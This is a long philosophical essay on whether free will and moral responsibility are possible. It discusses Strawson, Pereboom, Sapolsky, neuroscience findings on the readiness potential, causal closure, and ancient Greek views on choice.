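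Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, thinks step 2 asks for more than common sense does. He points out that our intuitions about luck conflict. Suppose two judges would each take a bribe, but only one happens to get a case in which somebody offers one. We ordinarily blame that judge more, although he had no control over which case he got. But we also ordinarily think that bad luck can't make anyone more blameworthy. Strawson's step 2 fits the second intuition and conflicts with the first, so he can't defend it just by saying that people believe it.

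Hartman also tries to explain why the step looks so plausible. We think of people like JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo's father, a sadistic dictator, brought him up to share his values. JoJo is not fully to blame for his cruelty, and he didn't choose his upbringing, so we infer that an unchosen character always excuses people. Hartman thinks this is a mistake, because JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to see how much moral reasons matter, while most people's unchosen characters include that ability. Hartman thinks a child who first acquires it becomes responsible for her actions to a very small degree. These actions help form her character, which makes her a little more responsible for later ones, until she is fully responsible as an adult.

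This is a plausible account of how we treat children as they grow up. It also shows that step 3 is too strong, since we hold people partly responsible for bad habits they never consciously chose but could have noticed and resisted. But it doesn't resolve Strawson's worry. JoJo and Ted had equally little say over whether they grew up with a working sense of right and wrong. If the child's first unkind act came from a temper and a degree of self-control she didn't choose, it is hard to see how she could deserve to suffer for it, even slightly.

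How much Strawson has shown therefore depends on whether deserving blame requires ultimate responsibility, as he believes. This requirement is hard to deny for the sort of desert that could justify eternal punishment, but much less obvious for the sort that justifies an ordinary reproach. Ted's flatmate might think Ted deserves a telling-off because he knew whose beer it was and took it anyway, and might still think so after hearing that Ted did not create his own character.

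### Pereboom's argument by elimination

Derk Pereboom doesn't claim that free will is impossible. He calls his position hard incompatibilism, to distinguish it from hard determinism, the older view that we lack free will because determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) says that hard determinism has few defenders today, largely because of quantum mechanics. Pereboom thinks we lack free will whether or not determinism is true, and his case, as Caruso (2014) summarises it, eliminates the alternatives one at a time:

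- **Compatibilism** fails because there is no relevant difference between a man whom natural causes determine to kill and a man whom manipulators determine to kill.
- **Event-causal libertarianism** fails because it leaves the person unable to settle which decision occurs.
- **Noncausal libertarianism** fails because it either brings in causation under another name or gives no account of control.
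- **Agent causation** would give people the control they need, but it doesn't fit our best physical theories.

Event-causal libertarianism also faces the disappearing agent objection, which resembles the luck objection. Pereboom's *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* illustrates it with Mark Balaguer's example of Ralph, who is deciding whether to move to New York. He wants to play for the Giants and star on Broadway, but he also wants to stay in Mayberry, marry Robbi Anna and manage the local hot-dog restaurant. Suppose these motives are equally strong and he decides to move. According to the event-causal theory, only events cause decisions, and here those events are Ralph's desires and beliefs. They made moving and staying equally likely, so they didn't settle which he would choose, and the theory leaves nothing else to settle it. The agent "disappears" in the sense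 that Ralph himself doesn't settle the decision, though we expect him to.

Balaguer replies that Ralph was the one who decided, and that a person in his position could not have more control than that. Randolph Clarke replies that the decision itself settles the matter and that nothing more is needed. If something earlier had settled it, the decision would not have been open.

Pereboom accepts that people can use "settle" in Clarke's way, but he uses it to mean exercising control over a matter. Event-causal libertarians themselves say that control depends on what causes what, and a decision can't cause itself to occur. This is a good answer to Clarke, but the event-causal theorist can still reply, as Franklin did to the luck objection, that Ralph controlled his decision because his own reasons caused it, though they might not have. Pereboom thinks such causes give too little control. His example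 makes this easier to see than the case of John and the poor box did, but he doesn't prove it.

An argument by elimination has to succeed at every stage. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident in each of Pereboom's four refutations and regards them as independent. She should then be only about 41 per cent confident that all four succeed (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Strawson's argument can fail in fewer places, but it concerns a more demanding kind of responsibility.

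### What remains without desert

Pereboom thinks we could give up desert and keep most of what we value. Ted's flatmate could still ask him why he took the beer, tell him that it was inconsiderate and expect him to apologise. On his account, such blame is forward-looking. It protects people from further harm, helps repair the relationship and encourages the wrongdoer to improve. In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, Pereboom and Caruso add that we could still call actions bad. A serial killer's actions are terrible even if he has a degenerative brain disease and may not be blameworthy.

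Resentment and guilt would have to change, because both seem to imply that somebody deserves blame. Pereboom and Caruso suggest that disappointment and sorrow could take their place, so someone who had behaved badly would feel deeply sorry and resolve not to do it again. Gratitude would mostly survive, because we can be thankful to a small child for a kindness without thinking that she deserves credit. Pereboom and Caruso accept that someone whose partner has just hurt him badly may be unable to avoid anger, but think that he could later stop treating it as a reason to hurt her back.

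Criminal law would change most, because nobody could justify punishing offenders by saying they deserved it. Pereboom and Caruso compare dangerous criminals to people with infectious diseases. We may quarantine a carrier who is not to blame for her illness, because others have a right to protect themselves. But we may not make the quarantine harsher than safety requires, and we ought to try to cure her. In the same way, a state could detain a violent man but would have to keep him in decent conditions and try to rehabilitate him. For minor crimes, it might only be allowed to monitor offenders.

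Michael Corrado raises the serious objection that such a system would draw in too many people, since merely being dangerous would be enough. We quarantine carriers before they infect anyone, and the same reasoning seems to allow the state to detain a man who has never committed a crime if it has good evidence that he will. Traditional theories of punishment forbid this because he has done nothing to deserve it. Pereboom and Caruso can't give that reason, so they need a different one, such as that predictions of crime are unreliable or that people would fear a state with this power.

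### The argument from science

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, presents the best-known scientific case against free will in *Determined* (2023). To explain why someone did something, he traces the causes back from brain activity a second earlier to the person's hormones that morning, adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes and the culture of distant ancestors. He concludes that these causes leave no room for free will. To persuade him otherwise, someone would have to show him a neuron whose activity did not depend on any of this history.

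Sapolsky describes a man collecting rubbish at a university graduation ceremony. He thinks that if the man and a graduate had exchanged genes, upbringing and everything else that happened to them, they would have exchanged places too. Philosophy Now's *Determined by Robert Sapolsky*, a favourable review, reports his conclusion that chance alone explains the difference between such lives. The reviewer rejects the reply that some people overcome a bad start by determination, or "grit", because grit also comes from genes and environment, which is Strawson's argument with biological detail added.

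In *Determined*, a review of the book, Fischer writes that Sapolsky wants to convince us that we are not free, not morally responsible and not even active agents. Biology alone can't show this. A compatibilist can accept every step of Sapolsky's history and still say that Ted chose freely, because compatibilists think free choices can have causes. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2025), in the newsletter post *Reader's Digest*, criticises another reviewer, Jessica Riskin, for missing this point. Riskin argues that science can't disprove free will because the question is philosophical. Setiya agrees that it is philosophical, but thinks the main question is whether determinism is compatible with freedom. He thinks that by not raising it, Riskin lets Sapolsky assume that if he is right about determinism, he is right about free will.

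Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, says that the freedom Sapolsky argues against is not what people mean by "free will" and is not worth wanting. If a neuron that moved someone's arm were unaffected by that person's history, it would also be unaffected by everything they had learned.

Libertarians need a weaker kind of independence, in which the past influences a choice without fixing it. Most of the evidence about genes and upbringing is statistical, which leaves this possible. Suppose a certain kind of childhood raised a person's chance of committing a violent crime from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. This would be an important fact about violence and would make us reconsider blaming those who had such a childhood, but 90 per cent of them would still commit no such crime.

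Krueger, who accused compatibilists of changing the subject, argues from simplicity rather than from biology. He says that necessity and chance already explain what we observe, so libertarians, who add a "third force", have to prove that it exists. He doesn't see how they could. If a diner steals a brandy glass and says he could have left it on the table, we can ask why he didn't. If he leaves the glass next time, that proves nothing about the first occasion. Krueger compares free will to a "God of the gaps", which people bring in wherever their understanding runs out.

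In a review of Krueger's paper, the law professor Ken Levy (2026) objects that it misdescribes libertarianism. He says libertarians accept that earlier causes influence a free choice, as long as the person makes the deciding contribution. Krueger's charge applies to agent causation and to Levy's description of the person's role, since both add something to causes and chances. It doesn't apply to Kane or Balaguer, who use only reasons, neurons and chance. Their difficulty is explaining how these give a person control.

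Krueger also claims that if people chose their misconduct freely, punishment could not deter them. This is wrong if reasons influence free choices. A fine might reduce the chance that someone parks illegally from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, even if nothing determines whether they do so on any particular day.

### Brain activity before a decision

Some scientists think they have recorded decisions forming in the brain before people are aware of making them. The American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the classic experiment in 1983. They asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards each person reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that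 is visible only when researchers average many movements together.

The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and people reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before it. So the brain seemed to start preparing roughly a third of a second before the person was aware of the urge. Libet concluded that unconscious processes begin our voluntary acts, though he thought people could still consciously cancel a movement in the time that remained.

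Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and their colleagues reported a much longer delay in 2008. Fourteen people lay in a brain scanner, pressed a left or a right button whenever they wanted, and said which letter had been on a screen when they decided. A computer program could use patterns of blood flow in their brains to predict their choice up to 10 seconds before they were aware of making it. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of that accuracy may have nothing to do with an early decision. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could do about as well from a person's previous button presses alone, because people are bad at choosing at random.

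Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman obtained more precise recordings in 2011 from twelve people with epilepsy, whose doctors had put electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures started. They recorded 1,019 neurons while the patients pressed a key at moments of their choosing. Many neurons began to fire faster or slower about 1.5 seconds before the moment when patients said they had decided. Using 256 neurons in an area involved in planning movement, the researchers could detect a coming decision 700 milliseconds before that moment, with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

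Pereboom and Caruso, who are sceptics about free will, don't think such results support their view. They agree with Alfred Mele that the readiness potential may be an urge, or a preparation for deciding, rather than a decision. They also agree with Eddy Nahmias that the participants had already made the important decision when they heard the instructions and agreed to move at some point. Similarly, a driver who consciously decides to go to the shops doesn't consciously decide on each turn of the wheel, but the decision to go still explains the turns.

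### Noise that crosses a threshold

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene suggested that the readiness potential might not be a preparation for anything. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, it changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

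Here *I* is a steady input that comes from having agreed to move soon, and *k* is the strength of a leak that pulls the activity back down as it rises. The term *ξ* is a new random number each time, and *c* sets the size of its effect.

If the push and the leak balance when *x* is 22, and the person moves when *x* reaches 30, the activity will wander around 22 until a run of upward fluctuations happens to carry it to 30. Libet looked back from each movement and averaged the activity that came before it. In this model, movements always follow an upward drift, so the average would show a smooth rise even though no rise began with a decision to move.

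The researchers tested the model by playing clicks at unpredictable times while people waited to move. Participants had to press a button as quickly as they could after each click. If the model is right, they should respond fastest when their brain activity already happens to be near the threshold. A slow drift like the readiness potential did precede the fastest responses, even though participants could not predict the clicks and so could not have been preparing for them.

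In 2024 Jake Gavenas and colleagues showed that a simulated network of neurons can spontaneously produce slow rises of this kind, beginning about two seconds before it crosses a threshold. Their model also correctly predicted a pattern in recordings from neurons in people's brains. So the early changes that Fried's team saw may come from fluctuations too. The noise theory removes the main reason for thinking that the brain has decided roughly a third of a second before the person knows. But it doesn't show that conscious intentions cause movements, since crossing the threshold might itself be unconscious.

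The experiments also concern choices that people have no reason to make one way or the other. In 2019, Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik compared these with choices that matter. Eighteen people chose between pairs of charities. In some trials their choice could send $1,000 to the charity they preferred, and in others both charities would get $500 whichever button they pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the pointless choices but not before the ones that mattered. The study was small, and other brain activity may come before important decisions without showing up as a readiness potential. But the result is a strong reason not to generalise from wrist movements to choices people have reasons for, even minor ones.

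Libet's basic timings have held up fairly well, though they are less certain than their fame suggests. Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese combined 37 studies in 2021 and found a broadly similar order of events. But only a few of those studies allowed them to compare the start of brain activity with the reported intention, and the size of that gap was very uncertain. In a 2025 experiment, Jean-Paul Noel and colleagues studied a paralysed person whose brain implant could trigger hand movements by stimulating the muscles. Neurons in the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, responded at about the time the person felt the intention to move. The experiment had only one participant and provides little evidence about earlier activity elsewhere in the brain.

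### What the recordings mean for each view

Early brain activity is in itself little threat to compatibilists, who think every decision has earlier causes and that people are unaware of most of them. It would be a problem for them if conscious reasoning never affected what people did, but Libet's experiment could not show this because its participants had nothing to reason about. Compatibilists have more reason to worry about evidence from social psychology that people often misunderstand why they acted and give reasons that didn't motivate them. Pereboom and Caruso think such findings could reduce the number of actions for which people are responsible, though not to zero.

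Libertarians who rely on chance need some important choices to remain open until people make them. A program that predicts choices correctly 60 or even 80 per cent of the time doesn't rule this out, because these libertarians think that earlier events can make a choice more likely. Nobody has predicted a difficult decision with near certainty well before it was made, but if scientists could do this for people like Ralph, there would be little room left for self-forming choices.

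The noise in Schurger's model doesn't help these libertarians. A computer can run the model with numbers that only look random, so the model's success doesn't show that the noise in a brain is undetermined. And if random drift settled whether Ralph went to New York, the luck objection would apply in its plainest form. Agent causalists can hold that the person pushes the activity over the threshold, but the recordings contain no evidence that anything besides neurons does so.

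Strawson's and Pereboom's arguments don't depend on any of these results. Libet assumed that an act could be free only if it began consciously. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that this demand is impossible to meet, because we would have to control the system by which we control ourselves, then control whatever controls that system, and so on. If Libet had found that the conscious intention came a full second before the readiness potential, Strawson would still have asked where the intention came from, and his argument would have been just as strong.

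## Whether an explanation of choice needs a physical mechanism

Nobody has traced, neuron by neuron, a choice like Ted's to leave the television and go to the fridge. Some people conclude that calling it a free choice explains nothing until somebody does. Others think we could fully explain why he got up without mentioning his neurons.

### Reasons and mechanisms

If Ted drinks from his flatmate's bottle and explains, "I was thirsty, and I forgot it was yours," the flatmate learns that Ted was careless rather than selfish, and that a label on the bottle might help next time. The flatmate would learn neither from an account of Ted's motor cortex, though a neurologist treating Ted for sudden arm movements would prefer that account.

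The flatmate's explanation may still depend on the neurologist's. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it caused it. People often have two reasons for an action and act on only one, like the woman who wanted both her glasses and her friend's company. Davidson could find no other meaning for "because" in such cases than that one reason caused the action and the other didn't.

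Scott Sehon thinks that explaining an action by its purpose isn't causal explanation. According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, he argues that determinism therefore doesn't threaten free will, because determinism is about causes. But Sehon has to say what makes it true that Ted left to get a drink. We would normally find out by asking whether Ted would have stayed if he hadn't been thirsty. If so, there is little reason to deny that his thirst was a cause of his leaving.

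Davidson's argument shows that Ted's reason must have made a difference, but nobody has to know how it did. In 1970 he went further and argued that a physical story must exist even if nobody can tell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* sets out his three premises:

- Some mental events cause physical events, as when Ted's thirst gets him off the sofa.
- Causes and effects fall under strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, though we may have no idea what they are.
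- No strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events. Someone may intend to raise her hand and fail because a lump of plaster falls on her head, and no law of psychology covers falling plaster.

Davidson concluded that Ted's thirst must also be a physical event, since only physical laws are strict. On this view, the flatmate can know why Ted took the beer without knowing the mechanism, but the flatmate's explanation couldn't be right if there were no mechanism.

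An agent causalist may ask why a choice needs a physical mechanism. In 1643 Princess Elizabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul could move a body, since pushing something requires contact and a soul can't touch anything. Newton's followers later accepted that gravity acts without contact, so her requirement was too strict. Explanation by mechanism also has to stop somewhere. We can explain a clock by its gears and the gears by their atoms, but when two electrons repel each other, no smaller parts produce the repulsion. Perhaps a person's causing a choice is equally basic. But physicists can say exactly how strongly electrons repel each other at any distance, and agent causalists have no comparable law. Ted also has parts, while an electron apparently doesn't, so it is reasonable to ask what his parts contribute to his choice.

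### The argument from causal closure

Many philosophers think that physics rules out any cause of action separate from physical causes. Their argument, applied to Ted, is as follows:

1. Ted's decision caused his legs to move.
2. By causal closure, something physical was enough to move Ted's legs, or to fix how likely they were to move.
3. Movements like this don't regularly have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
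4. So Ted's decision wasn't separate from the physical causes.

Ted may still have made a decision if the conclusion is true. Compatibilists can accept it, and so can Kane, whose theory uses only events in the brain. It is a problem for theories in which a soul acts on the brain, or in which a person causes choices over and above what his parts do. Someone who wants to keep the decision separate from brain activity could deny step 1 and say that decisions are by-products of that activity with no effects of their own. But this would hardly help a believer in free will, because Ted's decision would then have no effect on whether he went to the fridge.

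The evidence for closure comes from the history of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) draws on a study by David Papineau, who traced how scientific opinion changed about what can move matter:

- In the early seventeenth century, mechanical philosophers thought that matter moves only when other matter hits it. Leibniz saw that this left Descartes's soul with no way to act.
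- Newton's physics allowed forces that act at a distance and set no limit on how many kinds there were. His early followers listed mental and vital forces alongside magnetism and gravity.
- In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted the conservation of energy. A mental force could still exist, but it had to obey strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously might sometimes add energy. The phrase "nervous energy" survives from this period, when people thought that the mind stored energy and released it in action.
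- In the twentieth century, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that required any force besides those that also act outside living things.

By the 1950s few scientists believed in a separate mental force, and philosophers began to publish arguments that the mind is physical. Materialists therefore have some evidence for causal closure, the view that physical events have only physical causes. But the evidence is indirect, because physiologists have never traced every cause in a brain during a decision. A dualist can say that the soul acts only during decisions, though she then has to explain why researchers have found no sign of it in the many nerve cells they have examined.

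Philosophers also mean different things by closure, as *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* points out. Papineau has stated it both as the claim that physical effects have sufficient physical causes and as the claim that physical causes fix the chances of those effects. Some philosophers use it for the stronger claim that nothing non-physical ever affects anything physical. No experiment on nerve cells could establish this stronger claim by itself, because a non-physical cause that always had the same effect as the physical one would be undetectable.

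Step 3 is meant to rule out such a second cause. Two members of a firing squad may each fire a fatal shot, but it would be strange if every human movement had two causes, each sufficient on its own. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer remarked that "it is hard to believe that God is such a bad engineer". A few dualists accept the double causes anyway. Their view requires that Ted's decision would have moved his legs even without the usual brain activity, and no one has observed a decision doing this.

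Lynne Rudder Baker would rather give up closure than everyday explanations, such as that someone went to the fridge because they were thirsty. We can keep both by denying that thirst is separate from everything physical, since closure rules out this explanation only if thirst is separate. If closure did rule it out, Baker would be right, because we are surer that people go to the fridge because they are thirsty than we are of any abstract principle about causes.

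### Whether mental and physical causes compete

Even people who think the mind is physical may have trouble with closure. Most of them say that a brain state realises a thought but that another kind of state could have done so, and they therefore don't identify a kind of thought with a kind of brain state. An android, for example, might think about the square root of two even though its insides were nothing like ours, so that thought can't simply be a pattern of human neurons.

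Jaegwon Kim argued that a thought is redundant as a cause of an action if a distinct physical cause is enough to produce the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach. On the view Kim attacks, her desire for the peach and a distinct physical cause both cause her to eat it, although the physical cause was enough without the desire.

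One reply is that Jennie's desire and her brain state don't compete as causes. When a choir wakes the neighbours, its singers wake them too, but we don't count the choir and the singers as two separate causes. Similarly, if anyone whose brain is in Jennie's state must want the peach, her desire isn't an extra cause, as a second bullet would be in a shooting.

Another reply is that a desire is often a better candidate for the cause of an action than the neurons that realise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pigeon pecking at crimson tiles. If it pecks at any shade of red, redness makes it peck, and the exact shade is irrelevant. Similarly, someone who waves for a taxi would still have waved if slightly different neurons had realised his desire for one, but not if he hadn't wanted a taxi.

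This second reply seems to contradict closure, because the wave now has a mental cause and no physical one. Its defenders can avoid the contradiction by restating closure as a claim about laws instead of causes. Physical laws and earlier physical facts still fix the arm's movement, or the probability of it, whichever event we call its cause. This version of closure excludes a separate soul but still allows the desire to be an ordinary cause.

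Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, turn this distinction into a general theory. They accuse Kim of treating physical determinism and causal closure as the same claim. Determinism is a claim about physics, whose equations connect earlier states with later ones. Closure is a claim about causes, which those equations don't distinguish from effects. Newton's law *f* = *ma* doesn't identify either side as the cause. But an engineer who wants a car to accelerate changes the force, and can't usually change the force by changing the acceleration. Theorists of causation therefore write *a* := *f*/*m*, which means that the force and the mass set the acceleration. If a cause is something we could change in order to change something else, then people's desires can be causes even if physics is deterministic.

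Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, use the distinction to design a mechanism for agent causation. Their model has two levels. The higher level selects a goal, such as having a beer in one's hand, and feedback adjusts the lower level until the present situation matches the goal. The order in which the system selects its goals follows laws that lower-level states don't determine. Ohmura and colleagues identify this process of selection with the "I".

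But something in a physical system has to store that order and move from one goal to the next. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that physical states alone determine everything the system does when we describe it in the language of physics. Chisholm would not have recognised this as agent causation, because the past could still fix what the "I" selects. Separating closure from determinism is a good answer to Kim and helps compatibilists explain how reasons can be causes, but it doesn't give libertarians the open future they want.

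### Conservation of energy

Some philosophers think they can rule out a soul without examining any neurons. They argue that if a soul made a neuron fire, the neuron would gain energy from nowhere. Leibniz made an early version of this objection in the 1690s, and Dennett wrote in 1991 that people widely regard it as "the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism".

Physicists' reason for believing that energy is conserved weakens the objection. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved, roughly, that energy is conserved if and only if the laws of nature are the same at all times. Suppose gravity were slightly weaker on Mondays, so that lifting a one-kilogram weight by a metre took 9.7 joules instead of 9.8. Anyone who lifted the weight on Monday and lowered it on Tuesday would gain a tenth of a joule from nothing.

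Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that a soul would be an irregularity of this kind. Matter in Ted's brain would behave differently when his soul acted on it, so energy conservation would fail there while still holding in his fridge. Insisting without checking that energy is conserved in his brain assumes that no soul acts on it, which is what the objection was supposed to prove.

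Modern physicists think that energy can enter a region only by crossing its boundary. This conflicts with the proposal, made by some dualists, that the energy a soul adds in one place disappears somewhere else, so that the total stays the same. Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, gives the example that energy can't vanish in Cambridge and reappear in Lincoln. General relativity raises another problem for dualists. In the simplest case, where the soul's influence is a single number at each point in space, the mathematics requires that number to be the same everywhere and always. A human mind doesn't act everywhere and always, so its influence would have to be zero. Pitts leaves open whether more complicated cases would turn out the same way.

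A dualist can reply that the mind need not add much energy. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell and others compared the mind to someone firing a gun, who supplies only a little of the bullet's energy. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield thinks dualists must show that the gains would be too small for anyone to have noticed. Cucu and Pitts conclude that a decent objection to dualism has to come from studying the brain. If they are right, energy conservation adds little to the physiologists' evidence for closure.

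### The argument from coincidence

Pereboom has a different reason for thinking that agent causation conflicts with physics. Suppose that whenever a brain is in a certain state, physical laws give a particular pattern of activity a 32 per cent chance of occurring, and that this pattern is part of a certain kind of choice. Suppose also that people, acting as agent-causes, freely settle whether the pattern occurs. Nothing in physics governs how they settle it, so they might make this choice 10, 35 or 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how soon a rate of 35 per cent could be distinguished from 32 per cent.

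| Number of choices | Expected at 32 per cent | Range that would contain 95 per cent of results | Result if people chose it 35 per cent of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 32 | 23 to 41 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 320 | 291 to 349 | 350 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 3,109 to 3,291 | 3,500 |

If physics gave a choice a 32 per cent chance but people made it 35 per cent of the time, nobody could tell after a hundred choices. After 10,000, the difference would be clear, because a 32 per cent chance would produce a result of 3,500 less than once in a billion tries. The agent causalist must therefore say either that free choices depart from the physical odds or that they match them. Pereboom says that nobody has found any departures, and that a match would be too great a coincidence to believe. If the free rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance of its falling within one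 percentage point of 32 would be about 2 in 100. The chance of ten unrelated kinds of choice all matching their physical odds this closely would be about one in 10¹⁷.

Muller (2023), in *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, accepts that the argument works for deterministic laws but argues that it fails for statistical ones. Statistical laws do leave more room for free choice. If 32 per cent of a café's customers order tea, week after week, we don't conclude that the figure makes anyone order it. Perhaps free agents likewise act in line with statistical laws, while each of them settles a choice that those laws leave open.

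But we find the café's rate by counting customers, whereas Pereboom's 32 per cent is supposed to follow from laws that also hold where there are no people. We therefore need to explain why people's choices match that figure. The best explanation is probably that the brain state reflects the person's reasons. If everyone in that state finds the option mildly tempting, it isn't surprising that about a third of them give in. The physical state then accounts for the rate, and the agent only settles individual cases.

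Clarke's combined view also removes the coincidence, because the odds already include Leo's contribution. But then counting his choices could not show that he was an agent-cause, just as his sixty honest answers in a hundred could not.

Other defenders say that the odds don't stay at 32 per cent, because what a person does on one occasion changes them for the next. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer Pereboom. If the odds were 20 per cent on a thousand occasions and 44 per cent on another thousand, we should expect 200 choices and 440 choices, or 640 in total, and free agents' choices would still have to match that total.

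The easiest part of Pereboom's argument to resist is the claim that human choices don't depart from their physical chances. Nobody can calculate those chances, so nobody has checked. Physicists can't predict where a banknote blown across a square will land either, but they reasonably assume that the wind obeys the same laws as everything else, because those laws have worked wherever anyone could test them. Pereboom extends this assumption to brains, and his argument is only as strong as the case for doing so.

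### What a missing mechanism shows

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the sun had probably not lit the earth for more than 100 million years. He worked out how much heat the sun could have gained as its matter fell together under gravity, and knew of no other source that would last as long. Geologists and Darwin's followers wanted much more time, and they were right. The sun is about 4.6 billion years old and shines by nuclear fusion, which physicists came to understand only in the twentieth century.

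According to ScienceBlog's *The illusion of free will*, some chemists once dismissed genes because they knew of no chemical mechanism for them, even though the results of breeding experiments made no sense without genes. The article suggests that free will may be in a similar position. On this view, much of what we know about people makes sense only if they cause their own behaviour, and scientists may yet find out how.

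In other cases a missing mechanism rightly counted against a claim. Nobody should have believed the inventors of perpetual motion machines, or the mediums who said that spirits lifted their tables. One modern defender of such levitations has tried to account for the energy by citing cold draughts and changes in the medium's weight. Pitts answers that conservation holds separately in every place, so these effects would not be enough.

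How much a missing mechanism should count against a claim depends on how likely we would be to have found it by now if it existed. Suppose someone gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and investigators then look for its mechanism and find nothing. If they had a 90 per cent chance of finding it if the claim were true, her confidence should fall to about 9 per cent. If they had only a 5 per cent chance, it should fall to about 49 per cent. Kelvin lived before anyone knew that atoms had nuclei, so he was very unlikely to find the source of the sun's heat. By contrast, inventors had tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, and anyone could take one apart to see how it worked. Their claim also contradicted a well-tested principle, whereas the geologists' claim contradicted only the assumption that physicists had thought of every source of heat.

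The geologists also had evidence from rocks, which let them estimate how long layers of sediment had taken to form without knowing anything about the sun. We have similar evidence that people deliberate and act on their reasons, since we can change what they do by giving them new ones. It would be foolish to doubt this just because neuroscientists can't describe every step. But this evidence doesn't favour the libertarian, because a Ted whose choices were determined would also leave the beer alone if he learned that it was for a guest.

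Agent causalists have a further reason not to rely on the story of the sun, which ended when physicists found a mechanism. If neuroscientists found a complete mechanism for Ted's choice, agent causalists would say that it left out Ted himself.

### The burden of proof

Krueger puts the burden of proof on libertarians and Swinburne puts it on their opponents, because each starts from what he considers the normal position.

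It is fairer to ask for evidence from whoever makes a claim that the other side has no reason to accept. Someone can say that Ted took the beer because he was thirsty without explaining what his neurons did. But the claim that no free choice can exist without a known mechanism needs an argument, and the histories of the sun and the gene count against it, since the sun shone and genes were inherited long before anyone knew how.

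Saying that nothing physical was enough to make Ted get up, or to fix his chances of getting up, is making a claim about his brain. How choosing feels is poor evidence for that claim, because Ted can't feel his neurons and so can't tell by introspection what they were enough to produce. The view that physical causes are always enough is also a claim about his brain, and it goes beyond what anyone has observed there, but physiologists have a long record of finding such causes where they could look.

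This favors closure, but not decisively. Agent causalists could overturn it by showing that people's choices differ from the physical odds, but someone would first have to work out those odds.

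## Whether the belief came before the evidence

People had been praising and blaming one another for thousands of years before physiologists began to study nerve cells in detail in the late nineteenth century. Critics of free will conclude that the belief came first and that its defenders looked for support afterwards. But whether believers had any evidence from the start depends on what they believed. If Ted deliberates about whether to take a beer, it takes little evidence to know that his deliberation affected what he did, and far more to know that the past left his choice open.

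### What ancient writers were defending

The Greeks argued about blame long before they had a theory of choice. In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon says that Zeus robbed him of his wits when he wronged Achilles, yet he pays compensation. In the *Odyssey*, Zeus complains that mortals blame the gods for troubles they bring on themselves. An Athenian inscription of the fifth century BC records Draco's law on killing, which allowed a man who had killed unintentionally to return home. None of these examples, which Carlo Natali discusses in *Argumenta* (2025), involves a claim about whether the past fixes the future.

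Aristotle considered whether the sentence "Tomorrow there will be a naval battle" is already true or false. If such sentences are, he thought, then everything happens of necessity and nobody needs to deliberate. He called this impossible, because we see that some future events begin in our deliberating and acting. In Natali's view, Aristotle took it as evident that some events could go either way, rather than trying to prove it, and worked out what else had to be true, including that some chains of causes start with us.

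Aristotle's belief came before his theory, and he had some evidence, since anyone can see that people who think before acting often act differently from people who don't. But nobody observes that the same deliberation could have ended differently with everything beforehand exactly the same. Even if earlier events determined Ted's deliberation, it still led him to the fridge.

Historians disagree about whether Aristotle held this stronger belief. He wrote that where it is up to us to act, it is also up to us not to act, and Natali takes him to mean that a person really can go either way. Susanne Bobzien thinks this reading is mistaken. Powers (2023), in *Determinism and Freedom*, summarises the view Bobzien has defended since 1998. For centuries, she argues, philosophers thought people were responsible for an action if they caused it, and worried about how someone could be the real cause of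 an action if fate settled everything. Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder, which needs a push to start but rolls because of its shape. On Bobzien's account, no one asked whether a responsible person could have acted otherwise in a deterministic world until the second century AD at the earliest.

Michael Frede gave a similar history in *A Free Will* (2011). According to Bobzien's (2012) review, Frede found no notion of free will in Aristotle or the early Stoics and traced it to Epictetus, a Stoic of the first century AD. Epictetus thought a person's will is free when her choices are wise and nothing outside her can thwart them, so few people can have free will in his sense. Alexander of Aphrodisias, writing around AD 200, was the only ancient philosopher in Frede's account who defined free will as the ability to act or not act in identical circumstances. Frede was arguing against Albrecht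 Dihle, who thought free will was a common idea outside philosophy and that Augustine was the first to capture it.

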